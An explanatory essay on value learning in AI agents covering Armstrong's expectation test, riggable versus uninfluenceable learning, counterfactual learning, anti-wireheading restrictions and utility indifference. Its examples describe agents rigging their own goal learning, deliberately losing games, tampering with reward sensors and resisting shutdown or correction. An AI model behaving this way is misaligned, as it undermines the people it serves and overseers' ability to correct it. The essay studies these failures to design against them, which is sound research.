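Readers of *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* doubted that there was a special problem. In the post's version, which uses different numbers, the agent gets a single attempt, which always succeeds at the easy task and succeeds one time in ten at the hard one. Hearing that the hard task is the moral one cuts its expected utility from 0.275 to at most 0.1. One reader objected that all bad news lowers expected utility, yet an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't try to avoid hearing it. This is true of ordinary bad news, because avoiding it doesn't change the situation. A patient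 who throws away a test result is just as ill. But Armstrong's agent does better by its own standard if it never hears the statement, because its linking rule leaves the easy option with an even chance of being right. Under the stronger requirement, the agent would gain nothing by avoiding the statement.

An agent that meets the requirement, and scores its future acts by its future values, has no reason to avoid free information about values, facts or mixtures of the two. It looks for evidence about its values only when this would help it decide, so it would be indifferent to changes in its values if it had no way to affect the world. A designer might want a young system to be keener to learn its values, but Armstrong warns that an agent given an added reward for learning could avoid someone it expected to contradict what it had already learned.

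It is also unclear how to build such an agent. Armstrong suspects that the requirement may be too strong to be useful and that designers may have to limit the facts it covers. The 2014 post limits these facts to events that don't depend on which action the agent takes. Some kinds of manipulation still pass the original expectation test. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* gives the example of rewiring people so that they answer at random.

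### Should an agent trust its future values?

Armstrong notes that the test closely resembles a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs in 1984, under the name Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

where P₀ is the agent's probability now and P₁ its probability at some later time. On the supposition that it will later give A a probability of r, the agent should give A that probability now. In effect, it treats its future self as an expert. Anyone who obeys Reflection has a present probability equal to the average they expect to hold later, but the reverse doesn't follow. The clock watcher's average is in order, yet if they learned that a glance would make them two-thirds confident in "odd", they should conclude that the hand is at an even position.

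Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who violates Reflection will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. David Christensen's counterexample is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take LSQ tonight, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now, which is plainly unreasonable. If you remain doubtful, you might sell someone a ticket today for one cent that pays a dollar if you can fly, then buy it back for 99 cents once the drug has taken hold. You would lose 98 cents whether or not you could fly. Briggs argues that this loss reveals justified doubt about your future self, not incoherence in your present beliefs.

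Forgetting causes a similar problem. In William Talbott's example, you can see that you are eating spaghetti. You expect to forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on one evening in ten, so you will later assign a 10% probability to having eaten it tonight. That is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. Similarly, a drone that has read "at work" and knows that its log will soon erase itself should not return to 0.4 before the log is erased.

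In a case described by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with false ones of the mountains. You go by the mountains and arrive with your memories intact. But you would have the same memories had you gone by sea, so you now give the mountains a probability of one half. On the mountain path you could foresee this doubt, but you had no reason to share it yet because you could see where you were.

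Brainwashing is the case that matters most for values. van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Ulysses expected that he would want to steer towards the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast instead of adopting that desire early. An agent that expects someone to brainwash it should likewise keep its present values and, if it can, prevent the brainwashing.

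Briggs defends a restricted version of Reflection, which holds if the agent is certain that it will update by conditioning and that its evidence will be true. Few agents can be certain of this, so Briggs also gives a corrected version, in which the agent should discount its future probability by the amount it expects that probability to exceed what the evidence would support.

The drone can apply this correction. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that, after the message arrives, a fault will erase it and set the probability of work to 0.75, whatever the message said. The drone would then reach 0.75 with probability 0.61, through either the message or the fault. In those cases the customer is at work only about 61% of the time, so the correction is about 0.14. The drone's expected future probability of work has also risen, from 0.4 to about 0.49. The drone therefore fails the expectation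 test, but moving to 0.49 now would be a mistake. It should stay at 0.4 and get the fault repaired.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock offered a gentler defence of Reflection in *Reflections on reflection* (1994). As Briggs describes it, they argued that Reflection fits a mildly idealised reasoner, "Rational Joe", who is as likely to overrate evidence as to underrate it, so his errors cancel out on average. Briggs replies that most people know of one-sided biases in themselves that they can't correct. Designers of value learners should probably side with Briggs, since somebody who tampers with an agent's values will usually want to push them in a particular direction.

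### Why the test cannot define learning

Failing the expectation test doesn't by itself show whether an agent's present probability or its future one is at fault. Suppose an agent gives cake a probability of 0.5 and knows that it will give cake a probability of 1 after a conversation this afternoon. If the conversation is with its programmer, whose answer is good evidence about what is right, the agent should move to 1 immediately. If it is with an intruder who is going to overwrite its memory, the agent should stay at 0.5 and try to keep the intruder out. An agent built to always pass the test, by moving its present probabilities to wherever it expects them to end up, would move to 1 in both cases and so make the intruder's change before the intruder arrived.

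Briggs's own counterexample shows that the cases can be hard to tell apart. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at the fictional William James University, where the professors think it is legitimate to choose one's beliefs, and expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. If the university would ruin the student's standards of reasoning, the prediction is no reason to believe in God now. If it would teach the student to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, they should already be 90% confident that God exists, on the supposition that they will end up that confident. It may do some of each, and then the right answer lies in between. The student has to decide whether the change would be learning before they can use Reflection as a guide. The same difficulty arises when an agent works out its values in finer detail over time.

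Passing the test doesn't prove that the agent is learning either. *Superconditioning* (2024) builds on a result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about when a change of probabilities can count as conditioning. The paper proves that a shift from one prior to a set of possible later probabilities can be represented as conditioning in some larger space of possibilities if and only if it satisfies a generalised form of Reflection. If there are several sets of later probabilities, a single larger space can represent all the shifts if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities in each set.

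It is easy to keep the average probability unchanged. Suppose a technician ignores the customer's phone and spins a wheel that sets the drone's probability of work to 0.75 with a chance of 0.48, and to 0.077 otherwise. The average is 0.4, as it was with the real message, and one could describe the drone mathematically as having conditioned on something. But the wheel's result is unrelated to where the customer is. Flying wherever the wheel points would be worth 0.48 × 4 + 0.52 × 6 = 5.04, which is less than the 6 from flying straight home.

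## Learning processes that the agent can steer

An agent that can predict how its actions will affect what it "learns" about its goal has a reason to steer that learning towards whichever goal is easiest to achieve. The sophisticated agent in Cake or Death did this by choosing not to ask a question. Armstrong and colleagues give a general account of when such steering is possible and show how much of it the expectation test can miss.

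In this model, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. A learning process ρ is any rule that assigns a probability ρ(r | h) to each reward function r, given a complete history h. A value learner's prior over utilities and its linking rule together form such a process.

This definition covers many processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper, describes a coin lying on a rock. You can visit it in an hour, and you want to know which side will be showing in two hours. You start with even odds and become certain when you look. You can also turn the coin over while you are there, which lets you choose the answer even though the process looks like an ordinary prior followed by an ordinary update.

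### Two conditions on a learning process

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An environment, e, determines how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, and the agent has a prior over the environments it thinks possible. A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if there is a fixed set of probabilities η(r | e), one for each reward function in each environment, such that for every r and h

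ρ(r | h) = Σₑ η(r | e) × P(e | h).

Here P(e | h) is the probability the agent assigns to environment e after conditioning on h. The history therefore matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* expresses the same idea informally by saying that the result of learning should depend only on an outside fact that the agent cannot control.

The other condition concerns averages. Weighting the reward functions by their probabilities after a history h gives an average reward function, M(h) = Σᵣ ρ(r | h) × r. A learning process is **unriggable** if, for every history so far, h₀, the expected average

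Σₕ P(h | h₀, π) × M(h)

is the same for every policy π, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Otherwise it is **riggable**. If there are only two reward functions, an unriggable process is one in which no policy changes the expected probability of either, so the condition amounts to the expectation test.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, take the expected probability of any reward function r and substitute the definition of an uninfluenceable process:

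Σₕ P(h | h₀, π) × ρ(r | h)
= Σₕ P(h | h₀, π) × Σₑ η(r | e) × P(e | h)
= Σₑ η(r | e) × P(e | h₀).

The last step uses conservation of expected evidence, which holds here for any policy because the agent learns nothing about its environment by choosing a policy. The policy π doesn't appear in the last line, so the agent can't shift the expected probability of r. This holds for every reward function, so the agent can't shift the expected average either.

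An unriggable process also gives the agent a definite view of its goal partway through a history, namely the average it expects to reach. A riggable process doesn't, because that average depends on what the agent does next. With the coin on the rock, for example, there is no single probability of heads until you decide whether to turn it over.

### The child who asks a parent

The paper's main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask one parent, who will give a definite answer, and treats that answer as settling which reward function is correct. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child receives a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The learning rule is the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

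| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents' answers are independent, each with even odds | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

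If the parents agree, there are two possible environments. The banker reward function is correct in one and the doctor reward function in the other, so we can write down η directly. The child can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

If the answers are independent, there are four equally likely environments, and no η fits. Suppose one did, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

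1. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two environments remain equally likely: this one and the one in which both parents would say "banker". The rule now makes the banker reward function certain. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so η must give the banker function a probability of 1 in this environment.
2. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", two environments again remain equally likely: this one and the one in which both would say "doctor". The rule makes the doctor reward function certain, so η must give the doctor function a probability of 1 in this environment, which leaves 0 for the banker function.

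The banker function can't have a probability of both 1 and 0 in the same environment, so the process is influenceable. It is still unriggable, because the agent ends up with each reward function half the time, whichever parent it asks.

A child who knows both answers in advance can choose between them by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother leads to 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother.

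Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment with no effect on average. With independent parents, switching from the father to the mother turns a doctor into a banker in one environment and a banker into a doctor in another, so the two effects cancel out.

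The effects of choosing which parent to ask cancel only because the two environments in which the parents disagree are equally likely, and any new information is likely to upset this balance. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the example of a child who finds the mother's diary and learns that she favours banking. Before finding it, the child expected a reward of 5.5 from asking either parent. Now the expected reward is 10 from asking the mother and still 5.5 from asking the father, so the process has become riggable even though the diary is true and the rule hasn't changed. If the child had known that the parents agreed, the same diary would have revealed both answers and left no reason to prefer one parent.

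An influenceable learning process can go wrong even if it is unriggable. *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or to wash, and that accepts the first answer it gets. The infant answers at random. If the robot considers both answers equally likely from the adult too, the process is unriggable. But the robot has no reason to prefer the adult, so it will ask the infant if the infant is closer. Similarly, an agent in one of the gridworld experiments by Armstrong and colleagues asked the nearer parent. A rule that counted only the adult's answer would be uninfluenceable, and the robot would ignore the infant.

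### Learning the opposite

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can reverse everything it learns and still pass the expectation test. A fair coin decides which side the agent plays. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. The agent's goal therefore matches its side. Before the toss, however, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

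If the agent leaves the reward functions alone, it will be rewarded for a white win when the coin lands heads. If it swaps them, it will be rewarded for a white win when the coin lands tails. Both outcomes have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. Still, the agent should swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose that it wins 60% of the games it tries to win, can lose whenever it likes, and never draws. Leaving the reward functions alone is then worth 0.6 and swapping them is worth 1, so the agent will swap them and lose every game on purpose, even though its designers wanted it to win.

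The stronger form of the expectation test, which must hold given every relevant fact, detects the swap. The swap changes the probability that the agent's goal is a white win from 1 to 0 given that the coin will land heads, and from 0 to 1 given that it will land tails. The original test misses the swap because it averages over both cases, and the changes cancel out.

### When an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable twin

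The implication from uninfluenceable to unriggable has a partial converse, Theorem 4 in the paper. For any unriggable process, it is possible to construct another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, that meets three conditions:

- after any history and action, each observation has the same probability as before;
- after any complete history, the average reward function M(h) is the same as before;
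- the new process is uninfluenceable.

The two processes give every policy the same value, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of observations. There are usually far more such environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a reward function for each environment.

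The new environments may be very strange. In the chess case, we can imagine a world where it is settled from the start whether white ought to win, and the agent's "swap" changes how the coin will land and so which side the agent plays. If white ought to win and the coin was going to land heads, the swap makes it land tails, and the agent plays black and loses on purpose. Every history has the same probability and the same reward function as in the original game. Swapping would be right in this world, because the agent would be taking the side that ought to lose. But such actions don't change how real coins land, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may need "impossible" environments.

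For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues keep the original four environments but change the reward functions.

| What the parents would say | Reward function in the new process | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | −3.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |

A child who hears "banker" considers the first and third rows equally likely, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. A child who hears "doctor" averages −3.5 and 5.5, which gives 1. These are the original rewards, so the child will behave as before. Yet no parent would recommend the reward function in the first row, which penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor.

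*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gets the same result with ordinary reward functions by adding a ghost. The ghost has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child then has one fact to discover, and the probability of each answer is the same as with independent parents. Finding the ghost's diary would do no harm, because it would tell the child what either parent would say.

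The theorem is about equivalent behaviour, so it gives designers little reassurance about the original process. If the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which parent the child asks, even if the choice can be redescribed mathematically.

### Giving up reward to control the result

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept an outcome that is worse under every reward function it could end up with. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" to another if, from some point on, every possible outcome of the second is better than every possible outcome of the first under every reward function the process might select.

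Suppose again that the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", but that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| By the banker reward function | 9 | 10 |
| By the doctor reward function | 0 | 1 |
| By the function the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in the first two rows, but the child compares the figures in the last row and asks the mother. It gives up 1 unit of reward by either standard to ensure that the more generous one applies.

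A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more disturbing example with the same structure. An agent can either give someone heroin or first ask whether they want to try it. If it gives them heroin, it will see their ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and the agent will adopt a reward function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both reward functions, but the agent gives the heroin anyway because it expects a reward of 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking.

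An agent can also steer its learning process after it acts, to justify what it has done. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can cook or wash and that sets its own task by pressing a lever. Suppose that cooking the available pizzas is worth 1 if cooking is the right task and 0 otherwise, that each step subtracts 0.05, and that the robot considers the two tasks equally likely until it presses a lever. If it cooks and stops after one step, it gets 0.95 by the cooking standard and −0.05 by the washing standard, for an average of 0.45. If it cooks and then spends three more steps going to the "cook" lever, it gets 0.8. It therefore goes to the lever, even though the extra steps produce no more food and lower its score by both standards.

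Proposition 6 in the paper shows that an agent never sacrifices reward with certainty if its learning process is unriggable and it maximises the expected reward of the function it will end up with. The proof supposes that the agent does sacrifice reward with certainty, by choosing a worse policy over a better one. For each reward function, we can then pick a threshold that lies below every outcome of the better policy and above every outcome of the worse one. The agent can't shift the expected reward function, so the expected threshold is the same under both policies. The better policy's expected reward is above the expected threshold and the worse policy's is below it, so the agent would have chosen the better policy, which contradicts the supposition.

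This protection is limited. The chess player satisfies Proposition 6 but still loses games on purpose, because doing so is not worse by every standard.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. Without the penalty for asking the mother, the child loses nothing by either standard. But Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but doesn't change how histories select among them. It also preserves weighted averages, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. For the child, one such relabelling replaces each function with a copy that subtracts 1 for asking the mother. Whether a riggable process causes an obvious loss therefore depends on its reward functions,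 and a designer who tests it on one set may see nothing wrong.

### Is a rigged result drift?

The child who knows both answers and asks the mother has followed a fixed rule exactly. The result is a value update, not value drift, as it was with the drone that typed an address into its own log.

But this isn't learning in the ordinary sense. The child knew what the mother would say and found out nothing by asking. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that a process whose expected result the agent can influence is not "learning" as people commonly understand the word. *Learning and manipulating learning* considers reserving the word for unriggable processes, but keeps the broader use because people generally describe asking a programmer as learning, even though it is "very much riggable".

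So a value update is not always learning. Counting rigged results as drift would obscure the fact that the two need different repairs. An engineer can repair drift by comparing the agent's prior, candidates and linking rule with the original record and restoring whatever has changed. If the agent has rigged its learning, this comparison will show no change because the fault is in the original rule, which the engineer needs to replace.

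### Facts that the agent cannot choose

A better rule has to treat what people say as evidence of something else. Suppose the delivery drone again assigns a 60% probability to its customer being at home and 40% to their being at work, and that a correct delivery is worth 10. Flying to the workplace now uses extra energy, which reduces the payoff by 2. The drone can ask a neutral question, which the customer will answer truthfully, or it can pester the customer until they say "home" wherever they are.

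| What makes an address correct | Ask neutrally | Pester the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer names it | 9.2 | 10 |
| The customer was there when they placed the order | 9.2 | 6 |

Under the first rule, the drone can make home the correct address by getting the customer to say so. Under the second, an answer the customer would give in either place is not evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of home after pestering the customer is (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6, the same as before. The drone would then fly home with a 40% chance of being wrong, so it does better to ask neutrally.

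Armstrong and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated a similar delivery robot in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Armstrong argued that if the rule is "the human says home delivery, if asked", a robot trying to save energy will force the human to say it. Christiano thought that nobody would naturally write such a rule. In the usual Bayesian approach, a person's values exist before the agent's first action and cause what the person says. Christiano argued that rigging could arise only if designers directly specified how the agent should react to observations, without modelling what produces them, or if their model made the person's values an effect of the agent's actions. Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning, probably including those based on human approval, do not meet these conditions for avoiding rigging.

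The requirement is easy to break by accident. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. As long as the bot can send only one fixed request, it can't affect whether a user knows the password. Once it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them in. The designers didn't change the rule, but by giving the bot more freedom they let it control the fact it was supposed to check.

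A rule can have a mistaken model of people without being riggable. In the 2016 debate, the commenter jessicata considered an agent that thinks a person has a 40% chance of liking heroin (worth 5 to them) and a 60% chance of disliking it (worth −5). The agent assumes that the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin has an expected value of −1 and would teach the agent no more than asking without giving it, so the agent doesn't give it. The agent's model is wrong if the drug would make almost anyone ask for more. But because the agent doesn't expect the drug to change the person's answer, it sees nothing to gain from steering.

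Rohin Shah made a related argument about assistance games, which *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes and disputes. He argued that rigging can occur if the part of a system that plans knows something that the part that infers values doesn't, because the planner can then manipulate the inference. An optimal policy for an assistance game uses one model for both jobs, so it can't rig its learning relative to the game's prior. The post replies that a single well-informed agent could still do harm. If it assumed that people were perfectly rational, and knew that they refused heroin when asked but wanted more after being forced to take it, it might infer that they valued heroin whenever somebody forced it on them first. Shah agreed that this would be dangerous but attributed it to a bad prior or update rule, not to rigging. That distinction seems right,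 and it affects how to fix the problem. Making the agent's inference and planning consistent would prevent rigging, but it would not correct a false assumption about people.

The same post gives a case in which influencing what someone says may be legitimate. A medical system knows that an operation would help a patient but can't operate without consent, so it tries to persuade the patient to agree. The patient's consent is evidence of what they want, and it is also part of what makes the operation acceptable. An observer who saw only the system trying to get a "yes" couldn't tell whether it was respecting the need for consent or rigging its goal.

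An uninfluenceable rule is not necessarily a good one. *Reward function learning* points out that "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is "do what the infant says". A rule that never learns anything is uninfluenceable too. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that an agent could be certain from the start that its goal was to make its teacher smile. Such an agent could not rig its learning, but it would have a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection shows that uninfluenceability protects the process that selects the goal but not the people the goal concerns.

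It can also conflict with caution. The same post adapts the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An agent that immediately asks a random guard whether people want cake or death, and accepts the answer, has a proper learning process, though often a misleading one. An agent that first works out which guard is truthful, and commits only when it is sure, seems more sensible. But this procedure gives the agent time to interfere with the answer. If it is nearly sure that the truthful guard would say "cake", and death is easier to produce, it can leave without asking or force the guard to say "death".

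Designers who want people to be able to correct an agent while it is running face the same conflict. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the humans. One remedy is to make the agent's goal depend on what people would have said if the agent had followed a default policy. To avoid rigging entirely, designers have to settle many details before the agent starts, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. *Reward function learning* suggests that it may sometimes be better to accept a little rigging to keep the process correctable.

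## Designs that remove the incentive to steer value learning

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to steer its value learning in two ways. They can tie its goal to a fact that its actions cannot change, so that only evidence about that fact changes its probabilities and the agent learns more about the goal it already has. Or they can let an authorised person give the agent a new goal, and adjust its utilities so that it neither gains nor loses from the replacement.

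### Learning what people would have said

Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence the message, because it already exists. If the instruction instead refers to the envelope's contents an hour from now, the agent can write its own message. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what somebody would have written if the agent had stayed off.

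This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that its result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The designers choose a default policy π, such as staying switched off or walking over to a particular person. If ρ(r | h) is the probability that the original process gives to reward function r after history h, the new process gives r a probability in each environment e of

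η(r | e) = Σₕ P(h | π, e) × ρ(r | h).

To calculate it for a given environment, we work out which histories the default policy would lead to, apply the original process to each, and average the results. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula. They can help the agent find out which environment it is in, but they can't change what the default policy would have led to. If the child from the previous section has "ask the mother" as its default policy, the correct career is whichever one the mother would name, and the father's answer matters only as evidence of what she would say.

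Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money directly above it and a stethoscope directly below. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1. A standard agent accepts the first answer it hears, and if it asks nobody, it stays at even odds between the two reward functions. A counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run reward by trial and error, over 1,000 runs of each set-up. The table gives the rewards by the mother's standard.

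| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent, with even odds | Asks the father and follows the answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
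| They agree, with even odds | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to walk over to her and hear the answer before it counts. This takes four extra moves and lowers its reward by 0.4. The counterfactual agent avoids this loss by going straight to the money.

In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would make it a doctor. It earns 4.9 by its own estimate, which is half the value of the money minus the penalty for one move. Measured by the values both parents would endorse, it earns nothing and still incurs that penalty.

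The third row is weaker evidence. The standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it expects a reward of 5.2. Its true reward is lower because the parents disagree half the time, and Armstrong and colleagues count the mother as right whenever that happens. If the father had been the authority, the same behaviour would have earned the full 5.2. The result therefore shows that the counterfactual agent follows the authority its designers chose, even when someone else is closer, but not that the designers chose well. In the last row, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so the counterfactual agent can ask him and avoid the longer walk.

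Any uninfluenceable version of this process requires the designers to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. Here they also have to choose the default policy before the agent starts, and the process will bind the agent to that policy even if they chose it carelessly.

### Ruling out actions that corrupt the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) restrict the agent's actions, rather than redefine its goal, to prevent it from tampering with its own reward signal (wireheading). Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This gives it a motive to tamper, because false rewards can make an easily satisfied utility function appear correct.

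For any state s that might result from an action, the agent makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report a reward of r. C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth r, given what the agent currently believes about the candidate utility functions. These should match if the sensor works properly. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

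for every reward r and every state s that the action might produce.

Every permitted action then passes the expectation test. For any candidate u with prior probability C(u), the probability that the agent expects to give u after seeing its reward is

Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
= Σᵣ C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
= C(u).

The second line replaces B with C, as the restriction allows, and applies Bayes' rule.

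One of their examples is a chess program that can reach either a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. Without the restriction, it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the second function gives a lost game a value of 1, so the program becomes certain of that function and scores the result as 1. The restriction forbids this because the altered sensor is certain to report 1, while the program assigns that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

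Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the highest reading. The restricted agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings these all led to states with working sensors.

The restriction still allows some tampering. In the neutral chess position, it allows a sensor stuck at 0 because both candidates predict 0 there. But it removes any benefit the agent would get from tampering, and Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent won't tamper by accident. They also assume that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and they leave open how to guarantee this outside small examples. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

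### When users keep correcting the reward function

Developers often train a reward function on human feedback and may keep updating it while the agent works. An agent that interferes with this process is feedback tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

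Two remedies keep the learning evidential. In direct learning, the agent maximises the reward function that the user intends and treats corrections as evidence about it, much as in an assistance game. If the agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as it can. In the counterfactual remedy, which uses the envelope idea again, the agent works out which reward function the user would have given it under a safe default policy, such as walking to the user and standing still.

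Both remedies assume that feedback affects the world only through the agent's own actions and carries no useful information about anything except the reward function. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Even that can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent keen to know the user's preferences might interrogate the user by force.

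The remedies have different weaknesses. A direct learner never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how corrections relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation in the linking rule, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. A counterfactual agent can learn how users make corrections, provided users would respond the same way under the default policy. But it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. Suppose a gardening robot's default policy is to stay in the shed, but it digs up the roses and its owner tells it to leave flowers alone. The owner would have had no reason to give that instruction if the robot had stayed in the shed, so the robot may ignore it.

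An agent that treats corrections as evidence can resist a correction to the rule by which it interprets evidence. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make this general point about uncertainty over utility functions. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The delivery drone had the same fault when it refused a more accurate figure for the phone's reliability.

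### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

The other family of designs grew out of a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined an artificial intelligence whose goals nobody fully understands, with a guard ready to blow it up if it turns on people. The threat gives the system a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard. To remove this incentive, Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion.

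The designers choose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that will set off the explosives with very high probability. They then shift the utilities of all the worlds in which the explosives go off, so that the average equals the average for worlds with the same earlier history in which the explosives don't go off. The system can then no longer raise its expected utility by changing the chance of an explosion. The designers can make this adjustment without understanding the system's utility function.

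Armstrong later adapted the method to changes of goal. This design has no probabilities over candidates. The agent simply maximises one utility function, u, until an authorised signal tells it to maximise another, v. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Apart from constants left by earlier changes, the agent's utility after the switch is

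v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u).

Here E(v | u→v) is the value of v the agent expects if the switch happens, and E(u | u→u) is the value of u it would expect if the device blocked the signal. The agent therefore loses the value it expects under the new goal and receives the value it would have expected under the old one.

Suppose the gardening robot has a utility function that rewards short grass, and it expects to score 10 on that function. At noon its owner may send a signal that replaces the function with one that rewards wild flowers. The table shows the value of the switch when flowers are hard to grow and when they are easy to grow.

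| Expected score for flowers | Keep the grass function | Switch without correction | Switch with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 − 25 + 10 = 10 |

Without the correction, a robot that scored its future using whichever utility function it would hold at that point would hide from the signal in the first case and try to trigger it in the second. With the correction, it expects 10 whatever happens, so it won't give up even a small amount of grass to block or trigger the signal. Once it has switched functions, the two correction terms are constants and don't change how it ranks its options. If sowing flowers is worth 25 and leaving the weeds is worth 20, the robot's totals are 10 and 5, so it sows.

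Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v after it. Suppose the robot can mow now, which is worth 6 by the grass function, or wait until the afternoon, when a better mower would make the job worth 8. Even though it knows the signal will come at noon, it waits, because it plans as if it were going to keep its present function. The signal then changes that function before the afternoon, so the robot never mows.

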